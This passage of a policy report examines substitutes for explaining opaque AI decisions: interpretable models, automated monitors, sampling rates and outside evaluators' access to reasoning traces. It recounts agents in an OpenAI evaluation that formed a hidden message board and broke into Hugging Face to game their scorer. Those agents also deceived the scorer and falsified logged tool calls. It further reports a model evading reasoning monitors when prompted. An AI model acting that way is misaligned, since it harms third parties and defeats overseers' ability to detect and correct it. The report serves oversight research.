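The comparison with lithium fits a general-purpose agent less well. A lithium tablet stays the same after the trial, but a developer can update a hosted model, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. An agent may also receive tasks that nobody tested. Accuracy would then have to mean the accuracy of a particular version of the model on a particular kind of task, with the people on whom the deployer will use it.

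In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't always have to choose between accuracy and understanding, because simple models often do as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. A model with three short rules, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules may still be unjust, since one applies only to men, but a defendant can see that and object to it.

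Rudin also warns against adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody can tell from the explanation alone which cases those are. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

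Her argument is strongest for credit scores and much weaker for reading a claimant's letter or photographs, where no simple set of rules works as well as a large model. EIOPA's exception for images, video and text fits that distinction. A deployer can also divide the work between a model and a published rule, as the lender in Vienna could.

London and Rudin agree on more than their titles suggest, because both would reject an opaque model that is no more accurate than a readable one. They disagree when the opaque model is somewhat better. The comparison should then include the mistakes that people can catch because they understand the readable model. Let *e*ₒ be the opaque model's error rate, *e*ᵣ the readable model's error rate, and *c* the share of the readable model's errors that people catch by following its reasoning. The opaque model leaves fewer errors uncorrected only if

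*e*ₒ < *e*ᵣ × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the opaque model is wrong in 4% of cases and the readable one in 5%. The readable model is safer if people catch more than 20% of its errors. Catching 30% would leave 3.5% of cases wrong, while catching only 10% would leave 4.5% wrong and make the opaque model safer.

In the experiments described earlier, readers of traces often failed to notice wrong answers, which is a reason for caution about *c*. Those results may be weak evidence about simple models, however, because three short rules are much easier to check than thousands of words of reasoning. A deployer should therefore measure *c* for its own staff. The formula also counts all errors equally and leaves out whether the person affected can contest the decision.

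### Which purposes survive without an explanation?

A substitute that serves one purpose of an explanation may do nothing for another.

| Purpose | What can replace the explanation | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Tests against known outcomes, fresh decisions by people, limits on action | Errors that nobody tests for or ever finds out about |
| Contesting a decision | Rerunning the case with changed facts, or a person deciding again and giving reasons | Influences that nobody thought to test |
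| Assigning blame | Full logs, saved model versions and recorded random choices | Evidence of what the system had noticed or misunderstood |

Other safeguards can best replace an explanation when its purpose is to catch errors, provided that somebody eventually learns the right answer. Lenders learn only part of it. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them fail to repay, it knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong, but not how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. It could have an excellent record on approved loans and still have refused hundreds of people unfairly. To find those errors, the lender would have to ask people to review some of the refusals, or change facts in the files and run the agent again. Automated monitors can also look for errors, if they perform well enough.

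People can still contest a decision only if the substitute safeguard addresses their individual case. Telling the claimant in Lisbon that the agent is right 99% of the time gives her nothing to dispute. She needs to know, for example, that it treated the damage as gradual wear when her photographs show a burst pipe. Rerunning the claim without the plumber's invoice could show whether the invoice affected the decision. A fresh decision by an employee with the authority to reach a different result is better still. Under the GDPR, the insurer may still have to explain a fully automated refusal, even if its regulator accepts another safeguard in place of an explanation.

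When an AI's reasoning traces can't be read in full, assigning blame between companies is still easier than it might seem. Whether a developer or a deployer was careless depends mostly on what each had tested, disclosed and ignored, and investigators can find that evidence in the companies' test reports, contracts and emails.

A trace is harder to replace when the question is what went wrong inside the agent. A log can show that an agent attacked a computer outside its assignment, but it takes a trace like Astra's to show whether the agent had considered the limits of that assignment. If a web page manipulated the agent, a stored copy of everything the agent read may reveal the hidden instruction, but it will not prove that the instruction caused the agent's actions.

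### When nothing passes

A company without an adequate compensating control does not comply with the payment-card standard. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates applies similar logic to models that banks buy from other companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under the central bank's standards, a bank that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose. Read strictly, this would rule out every large language model, even for low-risk tasks such as sorting the bank's mail.

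A better default is to decide task by task. Before using an unreadable system, the deployer should list the purposes an explanation would serve in that task and show that a substitute serves each of them. If the deployer cannot show this, it should not use the system for that task. For sorting post, the list is short and occasional checks are enough. For refusing loans or insurance claims, the list includes giving the affected person reasons they can contest.

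The deployer should compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the work, not with an ideal decision-maker, because people cannot fully explain themselves either. An employee who refuses a claim may give a tidy reason that had little to do with the decision. But a claimant can question the employee and appeal to a colleague who may see the case differently, while a fault in the agent affects every similar claim in the same way.

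Refusing to deploy also deprives people of faster or more accurate decisions. A narrower use can often preserve much of that benefit. The insurer in Lisbon can let the agent pay the 9,000 claims it would approve and pass the other 1,000 to employees without a recommendation. Those 1,000 claims would take employees 500 hours a year, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000. When the agent pays a claim by mistake, the insurer bears the loss, and no claimant needs an explanation.

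## Can automated monitoring and sampling stand in for reading?

The insurer in Lisbon could have employees decide 1,000 refused claims again, but a company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day cannot have people check them all. It can use an automated monitor to check every run and have people read the flagged runs and a sample of the rest. This can replace most reading for catching known kinds of serious misbehaviour, provided that the monitor covers every run and somebody acts on its alarms. Neither condition was met at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Monitoring also doesn't explain a decision to the person it affects, so the lender in Vienna would still have to test its refusals.

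### How a run becomes an alarm

The company first decides whether to give the monitor the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, usually along with the agent's task. The company also describes what to look for, such as an agent opening a patient's record without needing it. The monitor reads the run and returns a score, for example from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certainly harmful).

Automated monitoring should score the run as a whole. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that installing a software package, looking up a password and contacting an outside server each looks ordinary on its own, and only the sequence reveals a break-in.

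To set the alarm threshold, the company tests the monitor on runs it already knows to be harmful or harmless. It counts how many of both kinds score above each possible threshold, then chooses one. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also raises more false alarms.

People then review the alarms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's current routine. Monitors check the available reasoning, the tool calls and the sequence of activity for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alarms page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody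 answers.

Some monitors check an agent's actions before they happen. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model can review tool calls that need special permissions, then block a risky call or ask the user about it. A monitor that reads only finished runs can't stop a payment made during one of those runs, but it can stop a later payment.

### Does a monitor need to see the reasoning?

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some tests, they changed something in the task and checked whether a monitor could detect that the change had affected the answer, much as in a cue test. In others, a problem had only a few solution routes, and the monitor had to identify the one the model took. In a third group of tests, the monitor had to judge whether the result had a particular property, such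 as whether code cheated.

They scored monitors with the measure that Yan and Hewitt later used, which multiplies the catch rate by the share of negative cases correctly cleared. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure but includes only changes that altered the model's output in at least 5% of instances, so that monitors do not have to look for negligible influences.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's further reasoning also helped. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power overall.

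OpenAI used a similar design for GPT-6 Astra. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, one monitor saw the inputs and the reasoning, another saw the inputs, outputs and tool calls, and a third had the full context. OpenAI ran the tests under normal conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that the full-context monitor did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The news site Forkast reports that the reasoning-only monitor caught less than 11% of the cases it should have when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight.

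Monitoring a model's actions can still work when its reasoning reveals little. According to the software company MindStudio, the action monitor in the decoy-server test caught every successful attack by Astra. MindStudio adds that OpenAI does not present this as a reliable general solution. An attack on a server consists of actions that a monitor can detect, but a monitor would have nothing to detect in a case like Samir's.

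A company that has both records should therefore use both, and count how many planted violations each monitor catches. If the action monitor keeps catching them while the reasoning monitor catches fewer each month, the traces are becoming less informative. Emmons and colleagues say their scores for legibility and coverage complement adversarial tests but do not replace them.

### Five harmful runs among 10,000

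Even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of a company's 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 4.75 harmful runs and flags about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 of its roughly 105 alarms are real.

The threshold changes these figures a great deal. All the rates below are invented.

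| Threshold | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 505 | 1% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 105 | 4.5% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 14 | 29% |

The measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the low and medium thresholds the same score, 0.94 (0.99 × 0.95 and 0.95 × 0.99), although the low threshold produces nearly five times as many alarms. The high threshold scores only 0.80, but it may be the only one a small company has the staff for. A deployer therefore needs both rates separately, and an estimate of how common the harm is.

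The medium threshold still greatly reduces the reading. At 80 minutes per trace, reading all 10,000 traces would take more than 13,000 hours, while reading the 105 flagged ones would take 140. If the monitor also marks the relevant passage and a reviewer needs only 15 minutes per trace, reviewing the flagged traces would take about 26 hours, or a day's work for three or four people.

But those people would find nothing wrong in about 21 of every 22 alarms and might start dismissing alarms without looking, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A second monitor can help. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and clears 90% of the false ones, about 14 or 15 alarms remain, and nearly a third of them are real. This calculation assumes the second monitor does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

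### What a sample can find

Reading a random 2% of runs means reading 200 a day. Each harmful run has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Reviewers therefore find a harmful run on only about 10% of days, even if they recognise every one they read.

Over 30 days, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95%. So random sampling is a reasonable way to discover a recurring fault, but a poor way to stop any particular run. It can also turn up kinds of harm that nobody told the monitor to look for.

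Sampling is less useful for measuring what the monitor misses. The monitor in this example misses one harmful run every four days, and people reading 200 unflagged runs a day would find a missed run about once every 200 days. The company would learn more by planting test runs known to be harmful. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted runs, its true catch rate is probably between 89% and 98%, though this estimate applies only to harms like the planted ones.

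In risk-weighted sampling, reviewers read a larger share of the runs that could do more damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 runs involve payments, deletions or access to private records. Reviewers could read 150 of those and only 50 of the other 9,500. They would still read 200 runs, but their chance of finding a harmful one would now depend on how well the company has guessed where the harm is.

| Harmful runs in the high-risk group | Chance of finding at least one, random sample | Chance with the weighted sample |
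|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 10% | 76% |
| 1 of 5 | 10% | 31% |
| None | 10% | 3% |

The company should keep reading some low-risk runs, because otherwise it could never discover that its guess was wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest test of monitoring so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI intended to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes about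 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied some private data.

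OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. The dates below come from its report and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an earlier board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
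| 5 July | Responders restoring a failed internal service notice unusual activity and open a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards on the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | Another security alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

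So Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. The alarm on 19 July came from a tool that tracks unusual account activity, not from anyone reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was monitoring reasoning at the time, but mainly in employees' use of coding agents rather than in research runs like these.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive the scorer.

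The claim still rests on hindsight, because OpenAI developed its current system after learning what the attack looked like. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised on the same days. Checking the claim was outside the scope of METR's investigation. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, objects that being able to detect misbehaviour in one run is not the same as raising a useful alarm across millions.

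The alarm on 27 June is a further reason for doubt, because the staff who received it decided not to stop the evaluation. A company can estimate the share of harmful runs it will stop in time as

coverage × catch rate × share of real alarms that people act on in time.

If a monitor covers 90% of harmful runs, catches 95% of those and gets a timely response to half of its real alarms, the company stops only 43% of harmful runs. OpenAI's reasoning monitor covered almost none of its research runs, so its catch rate hardly mattered. OpenAI now aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports closer monitoring of the agents' tools and actions. The 30-minute rule for pausing addresses slow responses to alarms.

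Even a small random sample might have revealed the message board, because the behaviour spread to so many agents. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, of which the 1,200 on the board made up 4%. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from an agent on the board. A few hours after the main board started, when about 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been about 15%.

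A risk-weighted sample would probably have done better still. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to take part. The longest runs on the unsolved tasks would have been a good place to start reading.

### How METR examined what nobody could read

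Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Since they could not read these themselves, they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search for patterns and pick out passages for people to check. The analysis used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

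On the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received a broader set covering agents that had interacted with the main board, and it substantially revised its account. For example, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. Selecting transcripts for signs of the intrusion had left out context that the researchers needed to interpret it.

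METR used random sampling to check whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

The researchers also spot-checked the AI agents' work and found serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check closely. METR is therefore less confident in its conclusions than it would be for a simpler incident, but it could not have done the work in six days without AI.

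### When the monitor shares the model's mistakes

The most troubling errors were in judgement. When one of the attacking agents submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent flagged the first's account as possibly exaggerated because other agents on the board had approved the change. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

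GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found no case of the analysis agents lying, but it could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed. Even an honest monitor may miss a bad argument if it was trained in a similar way to the model it checks, because it may find the same argument convincing.

Adding a second monitor helps less if the two are closely related. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports results from two monitors, both from the Qwen family. In the earlier example, a second monitor that repeated half of the first one's false alarms and cleared 90% of the rest would leave about 60 alarms a day instead of 14 or 15. It might also miss the same harmful runs as the first.

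A company can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from another developer, or one that works from different evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions classifiers that detect cyber abuse from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. These classifiers do not depend on what the model writes, though they can have their own blind spots.

Records of actions can also be wrong. METR found that about 7% of its transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, so OpenAI should explain how those transcripts differ from its monitors' logs. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning,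 so in this case their reasoning trace is a useful check on the action log.

### The price of watching everything

Reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the monitor. Monitoring 10,000 traces a day, at about 27,000 tokens each, means processing 270 million tokens, which costs $270 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Reviewing 105 alarms for 15 minutes each, at $50 an hour, costs about $1,300. A monitor that costs twice as much to run but raises half as many false alarms would reduce the daily total from about $1,580 to $1,220.

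Prices vary widely, and a monitor may have to read each run several times. After the attack, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring reasoning. A small deployer could have a cheap monitor score every run and pay for a better one only on runs with high scores, but any problem the cheap monitor missed would never reach the better one.

False alarms also intrude on other people's privacy. Reviewers open all 105 flagged runs, though nothing went wrong in about 100 of them. Counting the 200 sampled runs, they open about 300 problem-free runs a day. At the clinic, the traces of these runs could contain diagnoses, messages and the agent's guesses about patients who never knew that an agent had read their records.

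Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a paradox of traceability, in which the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. Their article came out of a three-day workshop of 30 experts, so it identifies problems and ideas but does not test solutions. One worry is that someone else with access to the records will use them for another purpose. For instance, an employer could use a coding agent's traces to judge the programmers who use it.

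They suggest basing access to incident records on people's roles, and setting different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. For example, a reviewer could see a flagged passage with the patient's name removed and ask for more only if the passage looks serious. The company could delete unflagged traces after 30 days and keep flagged ones for six months. With 10,000 runs a day, it would then hold about 316,000 traces, compared with 1.8 million if it kept them all for six months.

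Deletion also risks losing evidence. A thirty-day retention limit would have preserved the July transcripts until METR arrived, but not the first messages from May. Evidence behind decisions about individuals must be kept for as long as a dispute like OQ's lasts, so early deletion suits only the traces of routine tasks.

### Who should run the monitor?

When only the developer holds the raw trace, the developer has to run the monitor that reads it. The deployer should run a second monitor on the action log, because the deployer knows what its agent is supposed to do. For example, a developer may not know that a clinic's receptionists, and therefore its agent, should never open psychiatric records.

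Jenkins and colleagues argue that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. With a closed model, these are split between two companies. The developer can see that the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, while the deployer can cancel the appointment or payment. The developer should therefore send the deployer an alarm that identifies the run, the time and the type of problem. The deployer should report whether the alarm was real so that the developer can measure its false-alarm rate.

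The deployer could also write rules for the developer's monitor. The clinic, for example, might ask to be told of any run whose trace gives a patient's age as a reason for a choice. The monitor would return yes or no without revealing the trace. The developer would have to limit the number of such questions, because a rival could reconstruct a good deal of the reasoning from thousands of answers.

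A developer has reasons to set the threshold high, since alarms cost money to review and real ones may embarrass it. The contract should therefore state the share of the deployer's runs that the monitor covers, the catch rate on planted cases, the false-alarm rate and the usual response time. The deployer can check part of this itself by planting harmless runs that break one of its own rules and counting the alarms it receives. Someone from outside would have to check the rest.

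Depending entirely on the developer is also risky in an emergency. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, hosted models' safety filters blocked analysis of the attackers' material. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, which also kept sensitive data in-house. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI until the company turned them off. A deployer should have its own monitor ready before an incident, even if it can read only the action log. A deployer whose agent runs on an open-weight model can do all of the monitoring itself.

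## What can outside examiners check that deployers cannot?

A deployer can plant harmless violations to test the developer's monitor, but it cannot see which runs the monitor covers, what the developer rewarded in training, or how much the reasoning summaries leave out. An outside examiner can check all three if the developer grants access, and a few outside organisations began work of this kind in 2026. But their findings concern the model, so the lender in Vienna cannot learn from them why its agent refused an applicant.

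Davies and Bearman would let a few qualified people read raw traces that the public may not see: governments, accredited researchers, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) and independent verification organisations, which check developers' claims. These readers can sign confidentiality agreements, so rivals get little to copy and dangerous passages stay private.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outside examiners need more than ordinary access to a finished model. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Davies and Bearman cite a METR exercise, published in October 2026, that found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal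 monitors.

### Four developers open their traces

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it which confidential details could be published, and then released one public report on all four. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual models, it can repeat the exercise without waiting for a model release.

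METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed their means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

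No company could veto the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't infer anything from a company's absence. Companies could also redact confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It says it also avoided inviting comparisons between companies for the same reason, though a deployer choosing between two models would have wanted them.

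An examiner can still publicly disagree with the company that gave it access. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on material that Anthropic had not published, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This finding does not mean the risk was high, but a deployer with only the published report would have found it hard to reach.

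### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, but Anthropic has come closer to fulfilling its commitment.

Since October, six METR employees have had office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.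 Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to six weeks starting in early December and states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

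| Examiner and host | Can it read raw traces? | What can the host keep out of the public report? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, since the stated exclusions do not mention them | Details in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, from training runs, where available | Confidential details, including evidence behind a finding |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for a handful of models | Non-public details and all results on internal-only models |

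METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

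Limited access to staff is one of the main complaints. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

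UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's narrower access still covers results from training runs, along with the rewards and the available reasoning traces. Apollo could therefore look for signs that training taught a model to keep quiet, which Davies and Bearman rated as almost impossible for outsiders to verify.

Google DeepMind's published position is more conditional. Davies and Bearman quote it as saying that it may share raw traces "to bound latent capabilities" if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. An examiner would presumably have to explain beforehand what it hoped to learn. Anthropic applies a similar condition to architectural details, which it will "generally seek" to share when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks. This restriction is awkward because an examiner who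 reads every trace may still not know how much reasoning the architecture allows a model to do without writing it down.

### What the law lets an examiner see

The developers agreed to all of this voluntarily. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and, if those are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The articles do not mention reasoning traces, but their wording seems broad enough to cover them, though a developer could dispute that.

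The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models on the market, and to those versions' chains of thought where available. The Code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figure, and it exempts models that count as safer than one already assessed, or similarly safe.

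Two California bills, in their 2025 forms, dealt with outside examiners. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors by January 2027 and a way to report their misconduct, but it gave auditors no right to see a developer's traces. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. The bill left certifiers to decide whether to insist on reading raw traces.

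Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit does not alone determine whether the auditor may read raw reasoning. If a statute doesn't specify this, the developer and the auditor will have to negotiate it, and the developer has more bargaining power if it also chooses the auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI described its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That wording does not guarantee access to reasoning, because an auditor could assess controls from policies and interviews without reading any traces. OpenAI's head of global affairs has also called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

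### Safety cases with and without readable reasoning

Access is more useful when the examiner has a specific claim to test. A developer can provide one by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

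A safety case based on readable reasoning needs two claims. The first is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without working out the steps in writing. An examiner can test this by giving the model dangerous tasks with written reasoning switched off. The second is that a monitor would detect those steps in the written reasoning, which an examiner can test by asking the model to carry out a harmful plan without alerting the monitor.

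Such a safety case does not need every trace to be faithful. A model could give a false reason for a patient's thyroid diagnosis, and the case would still hold if the model could not plan an attack without the plan appearing in its trace. A sound safety case therefore gives the patient no assurance about her diagnosis.

The claim about written steps is also becoming harder to defend, because Astra can do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. A developer that had relied on Sol's results would have to test Astra on dangerous tasks before making the same argument about it.

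In September 2026, OpenAI published a statement on moving towards safety cases for training frontier models. The company says the embedded assessments complement that work. Transluce's agreement gives it access to safety-case documents.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make confidently. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

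1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models never attempted it in internal use.
4. A monitor would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, as a small calculation shows. If an examiner checks *n* runs and finds no attempt, and the check would catch a share *d* of attempts, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

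3 / (*n* × *d*).

For 100,000 runs and a check that catches 90% of attempts, the limit is about 1 in 30,000. If the traces deteriorate until the check catches only 10%, the limit for the same clean result rises to 1 in 3,333. The calculation also assumes the examiner knows *d*, which is hard to estimate for kinds of subversion nobody has seen.

Without readable reasoning, a developer has to argue that the model is too weak to do the harm or that its surroundings prevent it. This is fairly easy for Marta's shopping agent, because the bank enforces her spending limit. It is much harder for an agent that helps train its successor, because that agent needs wide access and a harmful change to the training data might look like ordinary work. An examiner could plant such changes and count how many the action monitor catches.

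### Independence, leaks and capacity

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the parallel imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their own examiners.

Outside examiners' dependence on developers for access is a bigger problem than their dependence on them for money. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although both use computing resources that developers provide. But an examiner that offends a developer may lose the access it needs for its next report. Transluce's terms partly address this. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and its unredacted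 findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Examiners may also leak secrets, especially if they work with several rival developers. METR therefore does not share its embedded team's work with its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But these precautions leave fewer people able to check the examiner's work.

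"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. At 80 minutes a trace, six people could read 36 traces in an eight-hour day. They will have to rely on samples and on AI systems that read for them, which have the weaknesses METR found at OpenAI. Krell wants the number of embedded staff to grow as the models become more capable, and until then he would treat the findings as those of a pilot.

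### How a deployer could use the findings

Suppose the lender in Vienna builds its loan agent on a Claude model. METR's team inside Anthropic could not look into the refused applicant's case, because customer data is off limits to it. A good report on the model would not be enough to judge the refusal either, because the examiner would not have tested the lender's instructions, its choice of data or its decision to let the agent see the applicant's address.

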